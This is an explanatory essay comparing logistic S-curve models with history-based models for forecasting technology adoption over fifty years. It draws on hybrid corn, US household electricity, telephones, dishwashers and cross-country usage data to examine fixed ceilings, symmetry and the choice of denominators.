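# Logistic and history-based models of technology adoption over fifty years

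## What does a logistic model assume about how adoption ends?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new product or technique among the people, firms or farms that could use it. The share of them that have it usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches some final level. Pierre-François Verhulst introduced one such curve, the logistic function, in 1838 to describe population growth. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis on forecasting, recounts that it became widely used for technology after Zvi Griliches in 1957 fitted S-curves to the spread of hybrid corn across US states.

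A logistic model describes the rise in adoption with three numbers, one of which is a fixed ceiling where adoption stops rising. A history-based model (a working label for several methods, not a standard term) takes the shape, speed or final level of the rise from the record of earlier technologies. The choice between them may hardly matter for a five-year forecast, which depends mostly on present growth. After fifty years, a successful technology has often finished most of its rise, so a forecast that far out depends on what the model assumes about how the rise ends.

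### Shares, stocks and sales

Adoption share is the percentage of possible users that have a technology at a given time. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, write it as the number of producers that have adopted, divided by a fixed number of potential adopters. Both the share and its ceiling depend on who counts as a potential adopter. In a town of 1,000 households where 700 own a washing machine and 350 own a dryer, dryers have reached 35% of all households, or 50% of the households with a washing machine. Eggler (1989), in *Quantitative Diffusion and Substitution Analysis and Their Business Application*, uses the same two products to show how one technology can limit another, because there will be no more dryers than washers. The dryer's ceiling is therefore 70% of all households, or 100% of those with a washing machine, and the 70% will rise if more households buy washing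 machines.

As Comin and Mestieri note, the measure also counts a company as an adopter whether one of its workers uses the technology or all of them do. Use can therefore keep growing after the share of companies that have adopted stops rising.

Adoption share describes a stock, how many users have the product now, while yearly sales are a flow. If each adopter buys one unit and never replaces it, yearly sales equal the yearly increase in the number of users, so an S-shaped adoption curve goes with bell-shaped sales that rise, peak and fall toward zero. Eggler points out that real products seldom meet that condition, because durable goods wear out and their owners buy again. Market share, a third measure, is one product's part of the total among products that do the same job, so the shares of all the competitors must add up to 100%.

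Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions, market shares and substitution (the process by which a newer technology takes market share from an older one) as interchangeable. Mixing them up leads to bad fits. Eggler fits one logistic curve to the total length of the power network in Vorarlberg, Austria, and another to the share of it that is cable rather than overhead line. Multiplying the two gives the length of cable in kilometres, which does not follow a logistic curve.

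### Deriving the curve

The usual derivation starts from contagion. People learn about a technology from those who already have it, so the pace of new adoption depends on how many adopters there are to pass the word on and how many people remain to hear it. Write S for adoption share and L for the ceiling, and let the yearly rise in S be proportional to the product of the two groups:

dS/dt = c × S × (L − S)

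At the start there are few adopters and the first factor holds growth down. Near the ceiling there are few people left and the second factor does. Setting k = cL turns the equation into

dS/dt = k × S × (1 − S/L)

which shows that the proportional growth rate starts close to k and falls in a straight line as S approaches L. To solve the equation, collect the terms in S on one side, split 1/(S(L − S)) into two simpler fractions, and integrate:

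ln(S / (L − S)) = k(t − t0)

The constant of integration is t0. Rearranging for S gives the logistic curve:

S(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

S(t) is the adoption share in year t, and L is the ceiling, in the same units. The growth rate k is measured per year. While adoption is still rare, k = 0.15 means growth of roughly 15% a year, or a doubling every 4.6 years. The midpoint, t0, is the year when the share equals half the ceiling and rises fastest, by kL/4 a year.

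Suppose that L is 80%, k is 0.15 and t0 is year 30.

| Year | Adoption share | New adopters that year (percentage points) | ln(S / (L − S)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8% | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 14.6% | 1.8 | −1.5 |
| 30 | 40.0% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 40 | 65.4% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 76.2% | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 80 | 80.0% | under 0.01 | 7.5 |

The third column would match yearly sales only if no units wore out. If a tenth of the units in use wears out each year, replacement sales in year 50 equal 7.6% of the number of possible users, while first-time sales equal only 0.5%. Total sales are then higher than in year 30, so a forecaster who watched only sales would not see that adoption had almost stopped.

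In a logistic model, adoption takes (1/k) × ln[F2(1 − F1) / (F1(1 − F2))] years to rise from a fraction F1 of the ceiling to a fraction F2 (Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki, 1982, *The Diffusion of Innovations*). From 10% to 90% of the ceiling, the logarithm is ln 81, so the rise takes about 4.39/k years. In the example, that is 29 years, during which adoption climbs from 8% to 72% of possible users. If k is below about 0.088, the same rise takes more than fifty years.

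The last column of the table, ln(S / (L − S)), is the Fisher-Pry transform, named after J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry, who published a model of technological substitution in 1971. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the adopted share to the share still to be adopted, and it turns a logistic curve into a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint. A forecaster can fit the line by ordinary regression and extend it.

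The forecaster has to supply the ceiling L before computing anything. If the example uses a ceiling of 100% instead of the true 80%, the values for years 10, 30 and 50 become −3.2, −0.4 and 1.2, and the line flattens. Wagenvoort derives the general rule that the line flattens when the ceiling is set too high and steepens when it is set too low. In the example's first ten years, though, the wrong ceiling changes the average slope only from 0.150 to 0.149.

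Even a very straight line is weaker evidence for the logistic than it looks. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki generated data from an exponential process, in which adoption is fastest on the first day and has no slow take-off, and then fitted the logistic's straight line to it. The fit explained 99% of the variance but put the speed of diffusion almost 50% too low, on a measure based on the expected time between two adoptions. They quote the probabilist William Feller, who complained that several other distributions fit the same growth data as well or better, so the logistic "plays no distinguished role whatever".

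### What the equation rules out

A logistic model assumes a constant ceiling, L, which can be below 100%. This assumption matters little over a short horizon. Suppose a second technology has the same k as the example, a ceiling of 95% and a midpoint about a year later. Both technologies are at 0.9% in year 0, 1.8% in year 5 and 3.8% in year 10, but by year 50 the example has reached 76% and the second technology 90%.

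Eggler gives two cases in which growth resumed after appearing to reach a ceiling. The number of cars in the United States seemed to level off around 1930, while car engineering was still advancing and demand for transport was still growing. The length of Italy's railway track followed three logistic curves in succession, each with its own ceiling. Both cases show that a pause in growth can be mistaken for its end, but neither series measures an adoption share, so they don't show that the share of households or firms using a technology behaves this way.

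Measuring adoption in units also means accounting for market growth. Wagenvoort notes that total energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1960, a rate that makes a market 2.7 times as large after fifty years. Wagenvoort still keeps the ceiling constant in the thesis's solar and wind forecasts, arguing that the problem becomes serious only after 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2050, but more than half of a fifty-year forecast made in 2026 falls after that date. Measuring adoption as a share of households avoids part of the difficulty, since new households enter the denominator as well as the numerator, but it does not account for changes in the fraction of households that want the technology.

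**Share never falls.** As long as k is positive and S lies between zero and L, dS/dt is positive. The example gives 80% for both year 80 and year 200. After the slow start, the fast rise and the levelling-off, many technologies have a fourth phase in which users leave for a better substitute. S-curve models typically omit this "death phase", and Wagenvoort removes it from the historical data before fitting. The omission is harmless when predicting how high a technology will climb, but it matters a good deal when predicting how many people will use it in a particular year fifty years away.

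**The slowdown mirrors the take-off.** The logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so the share d years before the midpoint and the share d years after it add up to L. In the example, 3.8% in year 10 pairs with 76.2% in year 50. The technology took twenty years to get from 3.8% to 40%, so it must take exactly twenty more to come within 3.8 points of the ceiling. The dates of the take-off and the midpoint therefore determine the date of the finish, without any information about the people who adopt last. The last tenth of households may be poorer, older or more remote, and there is no obvious reason why their pace of adoption should mirror that of the first tenth. Other S-curves, such as the Gompertz and the Bertalanffy-Richards, do not assume this symmetry. Wagenvoort warns that when only the early part of a curve is available, the choice of curve strongly affects the forecast midpoint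 and ceiling.

### Two explanations, two kinds of ceiling

Whether a fixed ceiling is plausible depends partly on why adoption follows an S-curve. In the contagion account, which economists also call the epidemic model, people delay adopting because they don't know about the technology. It would already benefit everyone in the pool of potential adopters, and they adopt once they hear about it. The size of the pool is an input to the model, and adoption stops rising when everyone in the pool has heard.

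The Bass model, a later version that is standard in marketing, adds people who adopt without any prompting from other users. In the form that Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, the pool of potential adopters is still a fixed number, m. One extension in the survey multiplies the rate of adoption by a factor that depends on price, so a price cut speeds up adoption without changing the size of the pool. Another extension lets adopters stop using the technology. Adding the same kind of term to the logistic equation, with 2% of adopters leaving each year, lowers the example's final level from 80% to about 69%. Adoption then levels off where the number of people joining equals the number leaving, so the final level changes with the leaving rate.

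In the threshold, or probit, model, everyone may know about the technology from the start, but people differ in what it is worth to them. Each person adopts when the cost falls below that value. In *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, Cabral traces the idea to a long-unpublished 1969 paper by Paul David, which showed how S-shaped adoption paths can reflect differences among adopters.

Suppose households' valuations of a machine follow a bell curve with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $300. About 2% of households buy at a price of $1,600, half have bought by the time the price falls to $1,000, and 84% have bought by $700. If the price falls by a steady amount each year, adoption traces an S-curve even if no one learns from a neighbour. If the price then stays at $700, adoption levels off at 84%, and fitting a logistic model to the data would give a ceiling close to that. But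 if incomes then rise until every household values the machine at $300 more, adoption rises to 98%.

The threshold account can also produce a fall in adoption when a technology has running costs, such as a subscription or fuel, because a rise in those costs can push some users back below their threshold. Comin and Mestieri instead assume that adopters pay a single upfront cost and can then use the technology indefinitely at no extra cost, so nobody in their model has a reason to quit.

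Adoption data alone will rarely show whether a contagion model or a threshold model is the better explanation. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki describe the contagion equation as an ad hoc assumption that makes some behavioural sense but isn't derived from how people decide, so the equation itself still needs explaining. They also criticise threshold models, which can generate almost any diffusion curve, including the logistic, with a suitable choice of how adopters differ. Tankwa cautiously concludes that S-curves are best read as empirical regularities, not as causal mechanisms or universal laws.

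If costs or incomes change after adoption has levelled off, adoption should start moving again under the threshold account but not under pure contagion. Both are likely to change a great deal over fifty years, so a ceiling well below 100% needs a reason that would still hold with cheaper machines and richer households. One such reason is that dryers depend on washing machines, but it holds only while washing machine ownership stays level.

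### Taking the answer from past technologies

A history-based model replaces some of these assumptions with evidence from the recorded adoption of earlier technologies. Its three main forms differ in what they take from that evidence.

The oldest method is comparison with past curves. When a technology is too young for its own data to fix the three numbers, Eggler recommends looking for analogies in other countries or in similar products. The forecaster takes the saturation level and the time penetration took from finished cases and applies them to the new technology. The method is transparent and needs little data. However, two forecasters who pick different predecessors will get different ceilings, and the method gives no way to tell which of them chose well.

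Another form does away with the ceiling. Comin and Mestieri work with use per head, such as the electricity produced per person, and describe its logarithm, y, with a curve that in its simplest version reads

y = b1 + b2 × t + b3 × ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The logarithmic term makes the curve steep at first and then flatter. The trend term, b2 × t, continues indefinitely, so use never has to level off. The curve therefore cannot directly forecast adoption share, which cannot exceed 100%. Theensuing shape depends on b2 and b3, which are the same for every country. These are estimated from the long historical records of the United States, Britain and France, and then only the lag and the height, b1, are fitted for each other country. The records behind such work are still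 growing. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries, including recent digital and renewable energy technologies.

The most recent form keeps the S-curve but constrains it with data from past technologies. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) assembled the growth records of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. In the thesis version of the work, Wagenvoort fixes the asymmetry of a Bertalanffy-Richards curve at one value for all technologies, because the evidence that it differs between them is weak. The spread of growth rates across the 120 cases then supplies a prior, the range of values considered likely before the new technology has data of its own. New data then narrow that range. The forecast is a distribution of possible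 paths and ceilings, whereas an ordinary logistic fit gives one path and one ceiling.

This last form drops the logistic's symmetry but keeps its other two assumptions, since each possible path still rises to a constant ceiling and never turns down. The historical record cannot really test those two assumptions, because Wagenvoort's set of 120 includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their own estimated ceilings.

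## Do widely used technologies level off at a fixed share?

Testing whether adoption has a fixed ceiling requires data that continue for decades after growth seems to have stopped. Such data exist for hybrid corn and for several household technologies in the United States. Ceilings close to 100% usually held for a long time, but adoption rose past most of the lower ones within a few decades. One technology that nearly every household once had is now disappearing.

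### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders make by crossing inbred lines. It usually yields more than older open-pollinated varieties, but farmers have to buy new seed each year instead of saving their own. Adoption share here means the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. For the United States as a whole, it rose from about 0.1% in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960, according to *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008).

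States differed greatly, which the national figure does not show. Griliches (1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states, and to 132 smaller districts within them. This work is in his doctoral dissertation, *Hybrid Corn*, which has the same title as his famous article. He chose each ceiling by eye, plotting a state's yearly percentages on logistic graph paper, which works like the Fisher-Pry transform, and trying different ceilings until the points looked like a straight line. He then dropped the observations below 5% and above 95% of that ceiling and fitted a line to the rest by least squares. Each state had between 6 and 16 yearly observations.

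| State | Ceiling | Growth rate k | Year adoption reached 10% of the ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 100% | 1.02 | 1936 | 4.3 |
| Wisconsin | 91% | 0.69 | 1936 | 6.4 |
| North Dakota | 65% | 0.43 | 1939 | 10.2 |
| Louisiana | 53% | 0.45 | 1945 | 9.8 |
| Georgia | 80% | 0.50 | 1948 | 8.8 |

The last column is calculated from the growth rates. The fitted lines explained between 89% and 99% of the variance in each state. Griliches advised taking these figures "with a grain of salt" because he had measured the fit on the transformed data and left out both ends of the curve.

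Griliches interpreted the ceilings as long-run equilibria. Hybrid seed was most profitable in the Corn Belt, the Midwestern region around Iowa and Illinois, and ceilings fell with distance from it. He took this to mean that some farmers elsewhere would continue to find the seed not worth its price, which is close to the threshold account of adoption. But ceilings varied widely even within states, ranging across districts from 50% to 99% in Alabama and from 60% to 98% in Wisconsin.

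Griliches also estimated some of the ceilings before adoption had leveled off. In Georgia, adoption began in earnest only around 1948, and the data stopped in the mid-1950s. His curve for the state puts hybrids on about 69% of the corn acreage in 1956, so the 80% ceiling was an extrapolation.

In *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, Dixon (1980) repeated Griliches's analysis with more than a decade of later data and better estimation methods. Adoption had kept rising through the late 1950s and the 1960s, past the ceilings Griliches had assumed. Meyers and Rhode, who drew on Griliches's archived records for their later study *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, describe adoption as close to 100% almost everywhere by the end of Dixon's series. Dixon also found that the Gompertz curve fit the data better than the symmetric logistic in 21 of the 31 states. The Gompertz curve grows fastest at about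 37% of its ceiling, then approaches the ceiling slowly.

Griliches replied in the same issue of *Econometrica* that he would respecify the model so that "the ceiling is itself a function of economic variables that change over time", instead of switching to an asymmetric curve.

The disagreement is about what causes the slow finish, and adoption data alone can't easily settle it, because a moving ceiling produces much the same shape as a Gompertz curve. For example, a technology with k = 0.5 might start at 1% adoption, with a ceiling that starts at 60% and rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 100%. Adoption grows fastest at roughly 35%, about half the ceiling at that moment, then climbs to about two points below the ceiling and stays that close for some twenty-five years. The finished curve looks asymmetric, with its fastest growth at about a third of the final level, even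 though adoption follows the ordinary logistic equation at every moment. In 1981 the economist J. S. Metcalfe described diffusion this way, as an envelope of successive curves, each with its own ceiling.

Griliches's explanation has some support in prices and yields, which changed enough that a farmer with good reason to refuse hybrids in 1945 faced a different choice in 1960. According to Meyers and Rhode, hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s and about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. The seed also got better. Sutch reproduces field trials from central Iowa in which the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred grew 41 of its varieties, introduced between 1934 and 1989, in adjacent fields. On average, yields were 1.16 bushels per acre higher for each year later that a variety was introduced.

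If the ceiling depends on seed prices and yields, however, a fifty-year forecast of adoption needs fifty-year forecasts of both. It also needs a reliable estimate of how adoption responds to them, which Griliches struggled to get. In his dissertation, he tried to explain year-to-year changes in adoption using prices and the yield advantage of hybrids, but the upward trend was so strong that these variables explained nothing significant beyond it. Four decades later, in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (Griliches 1998), he recalled being "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by time alone.

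Other researchers built models with movable ceilings. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared a static and a dynamic logistic model of the adoption of semi-dwarf wheat (a group of short, high-yielding varieties) in the United States. The dynamic model allowed the ceiling to move, the technology to change and farmers to stop using it. It fitted the data better, which is some evidence against a fixed ceiling, although more flexible models usually fit better. A good fit to past adoption also doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted how the ceiling would move.

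The simple logistic did work for hybrid corn in Iowa. Sutch gives hybrid shares of 0.7% in 1933 and 99.5% in 1943, both of which Griliches would have discarded as too close to the ends of the curve. A logistic through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a growth rate of 1.02 a year, the same as his estimate from the middle of the curve, so the early and late stages of adoption were symmetric. Iowa's commercial corn growers were a fairly uniform group, the technology suited nearly all of them, and adoption took only a decade, which left little time for prices or incomes to shift the ceiling.

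### Electricity and refrigerators

Household technologies spread more slowly than hybrid corn did in Iowa, so conditions had more time to change. The US Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* (1975) puts the share of homes with electric service at 8.0% in 1907, 15.9% in 1912 and 24.3% in 1917. Suppose a forecaster in 1917 had fitted a logistic to those three figures.

With a ceiling of 100%, the best-fitting line on the Fisher-Pry transform gives k = 0.13 and a midpoint in 1925. But the three points do not lie on a straight line, because the transform rises by 0.78 in the first five years and by 0.53 in the next five. A forecaster using Griliches's graph-paper method would therefore have chosen a lower ceiling, and at 34% the points lie exactly on a straight line.

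| Year | Homes with electric service | Forecast with a 100% ceiling | Forecast with a 34% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 34.7% | 33% | 28% |
| 1930 | 68.2% | 65% | 33% |
| 1940 | 78.7% | 87% | 34% |
| 1950 | 94.0% | 96% | 34% |
| 1956 | 98.8% | 98% | 34% |
| 1967 | practically all | 99.6% | 34% |

The curve with the 34% ceiling fitted better but was wrong within three years. A logistic has three free parameters and can usually pass exactly through three points of an S-shaped rise, so the straight line was no evidence for the 34% ceiling. The 100% ceiling did well because the forecaster would have based it on a judgement that nearly everyone would eventually want electricity and be able to get it, which was information that the data up to 1917 did not contain.

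The 100% curve was less accurate in the intervening years, and was eight points too high in 1940. Electric service had stalled at about 68% of homes between 1930 and 1935. In 1930 it reached about 85% of nonfarm homes but only about 10% of farms, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. Federal loans for rural lines began in the mid-1930s, and by 1950 about 78% of farms had service. The pause in the early 1930s was closer to the end of one curve and the beginning of another, but a forecaster looking at the national series in 1935 could easily have mistaken it for a ceiling. Griliches had noted in a footnote that a sum of logistic curves is not usually a logistic curve, although it comes close when the parts develop at similar times.

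Refrigerators took a similar path to the same level. Mechanical refrigerators were in about 44% of homes in the 1940 census and about 80% in the 1950 census, and federal energy surveys since 2000 have consistently found them in more than 99%. Nothing has yet replaced the refrigerator, and a household that gave it up would have to change how it shops and eats.

A technology that nearly all households use is only a limited test of whether adoption levels off at a fixed share. Its share cannot rise much further because it cannot pass 100%, so the assumption of a fixed ceiling can fail noticeably only if households stop using the technology.

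### The telephone

The share of US households with a telephone did not level off at its 1929 level, but first fell below it and later rose far above it. According to the *Historical Statistics*, about 35% of households had a telephone in 1920 and about 42% in 1929. The share fell to about 31% in 1933 and did not return to its 1929 level until around 1942. After the war it climbed quickly, to about 62% in 1950, 78% in 1960 and 90% in 1970.

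No logistic curve can follow that path. Growth in the 1920s was slow enough that a forecaster in 1929 might reasonably have guessed a ceiling of about half of all households. The fall after 1929 would have made even that guess seem too high.

During the Depression, the share of homes with a refrigerator rose from roughly 8% in 1930 to 44% in 1940, while the share with a telephone fell. This is probably because telephones came with a monthly charge, which a household could stop paying when its income fell, whereas a refrigerator cost little to keep once bought. If so, forecasters should expect interruptions in adoption mainly for technologies with a running cost, such as subscriptions, which are more common now than in 1930.

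By the 2000 census, 97.6% of households had telephone service, so a logistic drawn in 1950 with a ceiling of 100% would have been almost exactly right fifty years later. Landlines then began to disappear. In *Wireless Substitution*, a report from the National Health Interview Survey, Blumberg and Luke found that more than one in ten American homes had no landline in the last six months of 2005, including homes with no telephone of any kind. The survey's usual measure counts only homes with a mobile phone and no landline. These wireless-only homes made up 26.6% of households in the first half of 2010 (Telecompetitor, 2010) and 50.8% in the second half of 2016, their first majority, according to the survey report quoted by the library news site infoDOCKET. By the second half of 2022, 72.6% of adults in the survey lived in such homes.

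The decline has been quite regular. A logistic through the 2010 and 2016 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 73% for late 2022. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and a share of adults is not quite the same as a share of homes, but the agreement suggests that the logistic describes this replacement well. However, it could not have predicted in 1950, or even in 1990, when the replacement would start.

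Company figures give an impression of how the process ends. AT&T said in October 2026 that just 1% of its eligible customers still used copper voice lines (Keith, 2026, *AT&T Says Just 1% of Eligible Customers Still Use Copper Voice Lines*). The company was arguing for moving these customers to newer technologies, and its figure does not mean that 1% of US homes have a landline. Many landlines now run over cable or fibre. The federal survey counts these as landlines, but AT&T would not count them as copper lines.

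### Dishwashers

Dishwashers became more common in US homes after 1993, although they are the usual example of a technology that levelled off well below 100%. The federal government's household energy surveys found one in 37% of homes in 1980, 38% in 1984, 45% in both 1990 and 1993, 53% in 2001 and 67% in 2015. The figures up to 1993 do look like a plateau, or perhaps two.

Roughly 7% of households owned a dishwasher in 1960, and about 20% did around 1970. These early figures are imprecise, but they are enough to sketch what a forecaster might have drawn. One forecast below assumes that dishwashers would follow refrigerators to 100%, and the other assumes that half of all households would never want one or have room for it.

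| Year | Homes with a dishwasher | Forecast with a 100% ceiling | Forecast with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 37% | 45% | 37% |
| 1990 | 45% | 73% | 46% |
| 2001 | 53% | 91% | 49% |
| 2015 | 67% | 98% | 50% |

The curve with a 50% ceiling is almost exactly right for twenty years, so a forecaster who checked it in 1990 would have had good reason to keep it. It then falls slowly behind the survey figures and is 17 points too low forty-five years after the forecast. The curve with a 100% ceiling is too high from the start and ends 31 points above the survey figure. It reaches 99% by 2020, fifty years after the forecast, and nothing in the surveys suggests that dishwashers had closed the gap by then.

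The assumption that everyone would eventually want the technology worked for electricity but fails for dishwashers. A household can wash dishes by hand without much trouble, and in 1970 many kitchens had neither the space nor the plumbing for a machine. Kitchens change slowly, as builders put dishwashers into new houses and owners renovate old ones. That would explain why the share kept creeping up long after the dishwasher had stopped being new. It would also mean that the ceiling at any time depends on the housing stock, much as the ceiling for hybrid corn depended on seed prices and yields.

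Some limits of this kind last longer. When semi-dwarf wheat and rice spread through Asia from the 1960s, adoption slowed sharply once the varieties covered most of the irrigated land, because they did best with a reliable supply of water. A forecaster who knew the irrigated area could have set a sensible ceiling in advance. But farmers can irrigate more land and breeders can produce varieties that need less water, so over fifty years a forecaster would also have to forecast the irrigated area.

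### How the denominator makes or hides a ceiling

Mobile phones show most clearly how the choice of denominator can mislead. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counted about 110 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in the world in 2023. Many people have more than one subscription and others have none, so this figure is not an adoption share. The agency estimated that 78% of people aged ten and over owned a mobile phone that year.

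Subscriptions per 100 people depend on both the share of people who subscribe and the number of subscriptions each of them has. If 80 people in 100 have a phone and average 1.1 subscriptions each, the count is 88. If the average rises to 1.4, the count becomes 112, even though the number of people with a phone is still 80. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 to subscriptions would have seen the data exceed that ceiling, and might have blamed the adoption model when the mistake was counting each subscription as a person.

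A share can also rise because its denominator shrinks. Suppose a district has 100 fields of corn, 53 of them planted with hybrid seed, the ceiling Griliches gave Louisiana. If farmers stop growing corn on 40 of the other 47 fields, because the land is poor or another crop pays better, the hybrid share rises from 53% to 88% without a single new field of hybrid corn. US corn acreage fell a good deal between the 1930s and the 1960s, so some of the rise that Dixon found beyond the old ceilings may reflect farmers leaving corn rather than changing their seed. Working out how much would take acreage figures for each state.

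A narrow denominator can make a technology look fully adopted when most people still do not have it. In 1930, electric service was close to its limit among nonfarm homes but had barely begun on farms. A forecaster who counted only homes within reach of a power line would have found almost complete adoption and missed most of the later rural growth. AT&T's 1% figure likewise depends on which customers the company counts as "eligible."

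The numerator also needs a careful definition. The 2000 census asked about telephone service, which a mobile phone also provides. The share of households with some kind of telephone has stayed high, while the share with a landline has fallen sharply. In 1950, a forecast that nearly all households would have a telephone would have sounded the same as a forecast that they would have a landline, but only the first has held up over the decades. Over fifty years, a broad type of technology often stays in use after a particular device is replaced, so a forecaster should decide early which of the two the forecast is about.

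### Where the logistic does well, and which technologies get a record

The logistic usually describes a completed rise well. Comin and Mestieri call this the main finding of traditional research on adoption shares. S-curves fit the spread of hybrid corn and beta-blockers (heart drugs) across US states, the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors in four cities, 22 manufacturing processes in Britain, and various consumer goods. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, reported the same S-shape for combines, corn pickers and balers.

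Most of these fits were made in hindsight, when the final level was already visible or nearly so. Griliches used the logistic this way. He called his curves a summary device, a slightly more sophisticated version of an average, and declined to argue that the logistic was better than other S-curves. The curves worked as summaries because three numbers per state captured most of the differences between Iowa and Georgia. The ceilings were wrong only as predictions of where adoption would end.

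The logistic model forecast best for electric service with a ceiling of 100%, for the replacement of the landline once it was under way, and in Iowa. In all three cases, nearly everyone could use the technology, and the ceiling was set for a reason independent of the early data. The model forecast worst when an intermediate ceiling was inferred from a pause in adoption or from the straightness of a line.

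Even this mixed record is probably too favourable, because long series exist mainly for technologies that succeeded. Statisticians start asking about an appliance once enough households own one to justify the question. A product that stalled at 3% of homes and vanished seldom has a fifty-year series, and often has none. Our World in Data has a widely used collection of US adoption curves, drawn from more than a dozen sources, including the census, television audience research and books on consumer history. It covers refrigerators, microwaves and washing machines, all of which readers already know. Griliches said he chose hybrid corn because it was a single, major development with reasonably good records.

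Wagenvoort's much larger set of 120 mature technologies has the same bias, which matters most when forecasting a young technology. The histories of electricity and refrigerators can help with a technology that is already in a fifth of homes and still growing. They help much less with one that is in 2% of homes, because the forecaster also needs to know how many technologies reached that share and rose no further.

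## What changes when intensity of use is counted?

A household with one light bulb and a household with fifty electrical devices count the same in the adoption share of electricity. Once practically all US homes had electric service, that share could rise no further, however many appliances people went on to buy. Intensity of use is how much of a technology each adopter uses. If the share is a share of people, then

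use per head = adoption share × use per adopter

The example curve from the first section has a ceiling of 80%, and adoption rises only from 76% to 80% between year 50 and year 100. If each adopter also uses 2% more of the technology every year, use per head of population rises 2.8-fold over the same period. A forecaster who put a fixed ceiling on use per head because adoption had nearly finished would miss almost all of that growth.

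Intensity of use can also explain large differences between places that all have a technology. Comin and Mestieri cite a 1987 study by Gregory Clark, which found that how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries around 1910. A count of mills that owned spindles would not have shown these differences in intensity.

### What the CHAT dataset measures

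Surveys that record how much each household or firm uses a technology are rare, but governments and industries have long published national totals. The Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset collects these totals. It has yearly data on about 104 technologies in 161 countries, covers two centuries and ends in 2003 (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). Some series measure equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure output, such as tonnes of steel from a particular type of furnace, and a few count users, such as households with cable television. CHAT also has some true adoption shares, including the percentage of cropland planted with modern varieties.

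Researchers who use national totals don't have to decide who counts as a potential adopter. Comin and Hobijn note that this group can grow over time, because early use often leads to improvements that make a technology useful to more people. They also concede that totals are hard to interpret, because a rise can mean more users or more units per user, as with mobile subscriptions.

Researchers compare countries of different sizes by dividing each total by population or by GDP, and the choice can greatly change the trend over fifty years. If income per head grows by 2% a year for fifty years and the number of telephone lines per head stays the same, lines per unit of GDP fall by 63%. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) scales telephone lines by GDP and finds, across 25 technologies, that poor countries fell further behind rich ones in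 intensity of use over two centuries. *Technology and Development* (Kenny and Yang, 2022), which updates and extends the CHAT dataset, mostly divides by population and finds that countries converged, strongly for technologies that people consume directly and more slowly for those used in production. The two studies also cover different technologies, so the denominator may not fully explain why their findings differ. A forecaster who uses a historical trend from either study has to keep the same denominator.

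Electricity and card payments are measured in different units, so some researchers convert differences in use into years. Uruguay produced as much electricity per head in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, which gives it a usage lag of 41 years. This differs from the adoption lag, which ends when the technology first arrives in a country.

### How often does a logistic describe use?

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, concluded that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once intensity of use is counted. They used an early version of CHAT that covered about 115 technologies. Their test fits a separate logistic to each technology in each country and then checks whether the estimates make sense. Comin and Mestieri put the number of technology-country pairs at 5,678.

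| Result | Technology-country pairs | Percentage of the 3,921 judged |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5,678 | |
| Too little curvature to fit a logistic | 1,291 | |
| Technology obsolete | 466 | |
| Left to judge | 3,921 | 100% |
| Negative speed, technology not obsolete | 454 | 11.6% |
| Start date before the invention | 202 | 5.2% |
| Start date implausibly late | 336 | 8.6% |
| Growing ceiling | 1,098 | 28.0% |

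The published total is 2,084 failures, or 53% of the pairs judged. The four groups add up to 2,090, which is also 53%.

More than half of the failures come from ceilings that keep rising. This group includes cars, trucks, televisions, personal computers, cash machines, air freight and several kinds of steel. A rising ceiling is a real failure for a forecaster, even if the curve fits the data closely. But the headline failure rate depends heavily on this group, and without it about 25% of pairs fail.

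The other three groups are mixed. Cars in Tanzania had a negative speed because the population grew faster than the number of cars, so the negative speed is little evidence that Tanzanians were giving up cars. The rule for late start dates rejects, among others, estimates that put adoption 150 years after the invention. But Comin and Mestieri later used a different model and estimated adoption lags of 180 years or more for steam and motor ships in a tenth of the countries in their sample. Some of the 336 late dates may therefore be correct.

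The 1,291 pairs excluded for having too little curvature cover only the late stages of diffusion, the period a fifty-year forecaster most wants to know about. The test cannot show whether use in those cases was levelling off or still growing steadily.

The researchers classed a technology as obsolete if its speed was negative in at least half of its countries, reasoning that a superior competitor should have a similar effect everywhere. Fifteen technologies met this criterion, among them sailing ships, cheques, and steel made by the Bessemer and open-hearth processes. Setting them aside is reasonable when the question is how technologies spread. But a forecaster working while a technology is still rising can't know whether it will become obsolete, and a rising logistic would eventually have been wrong about all fifteen. If the 466 pairs involving these technologies count as failures, the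 failure rate becomes 58%.

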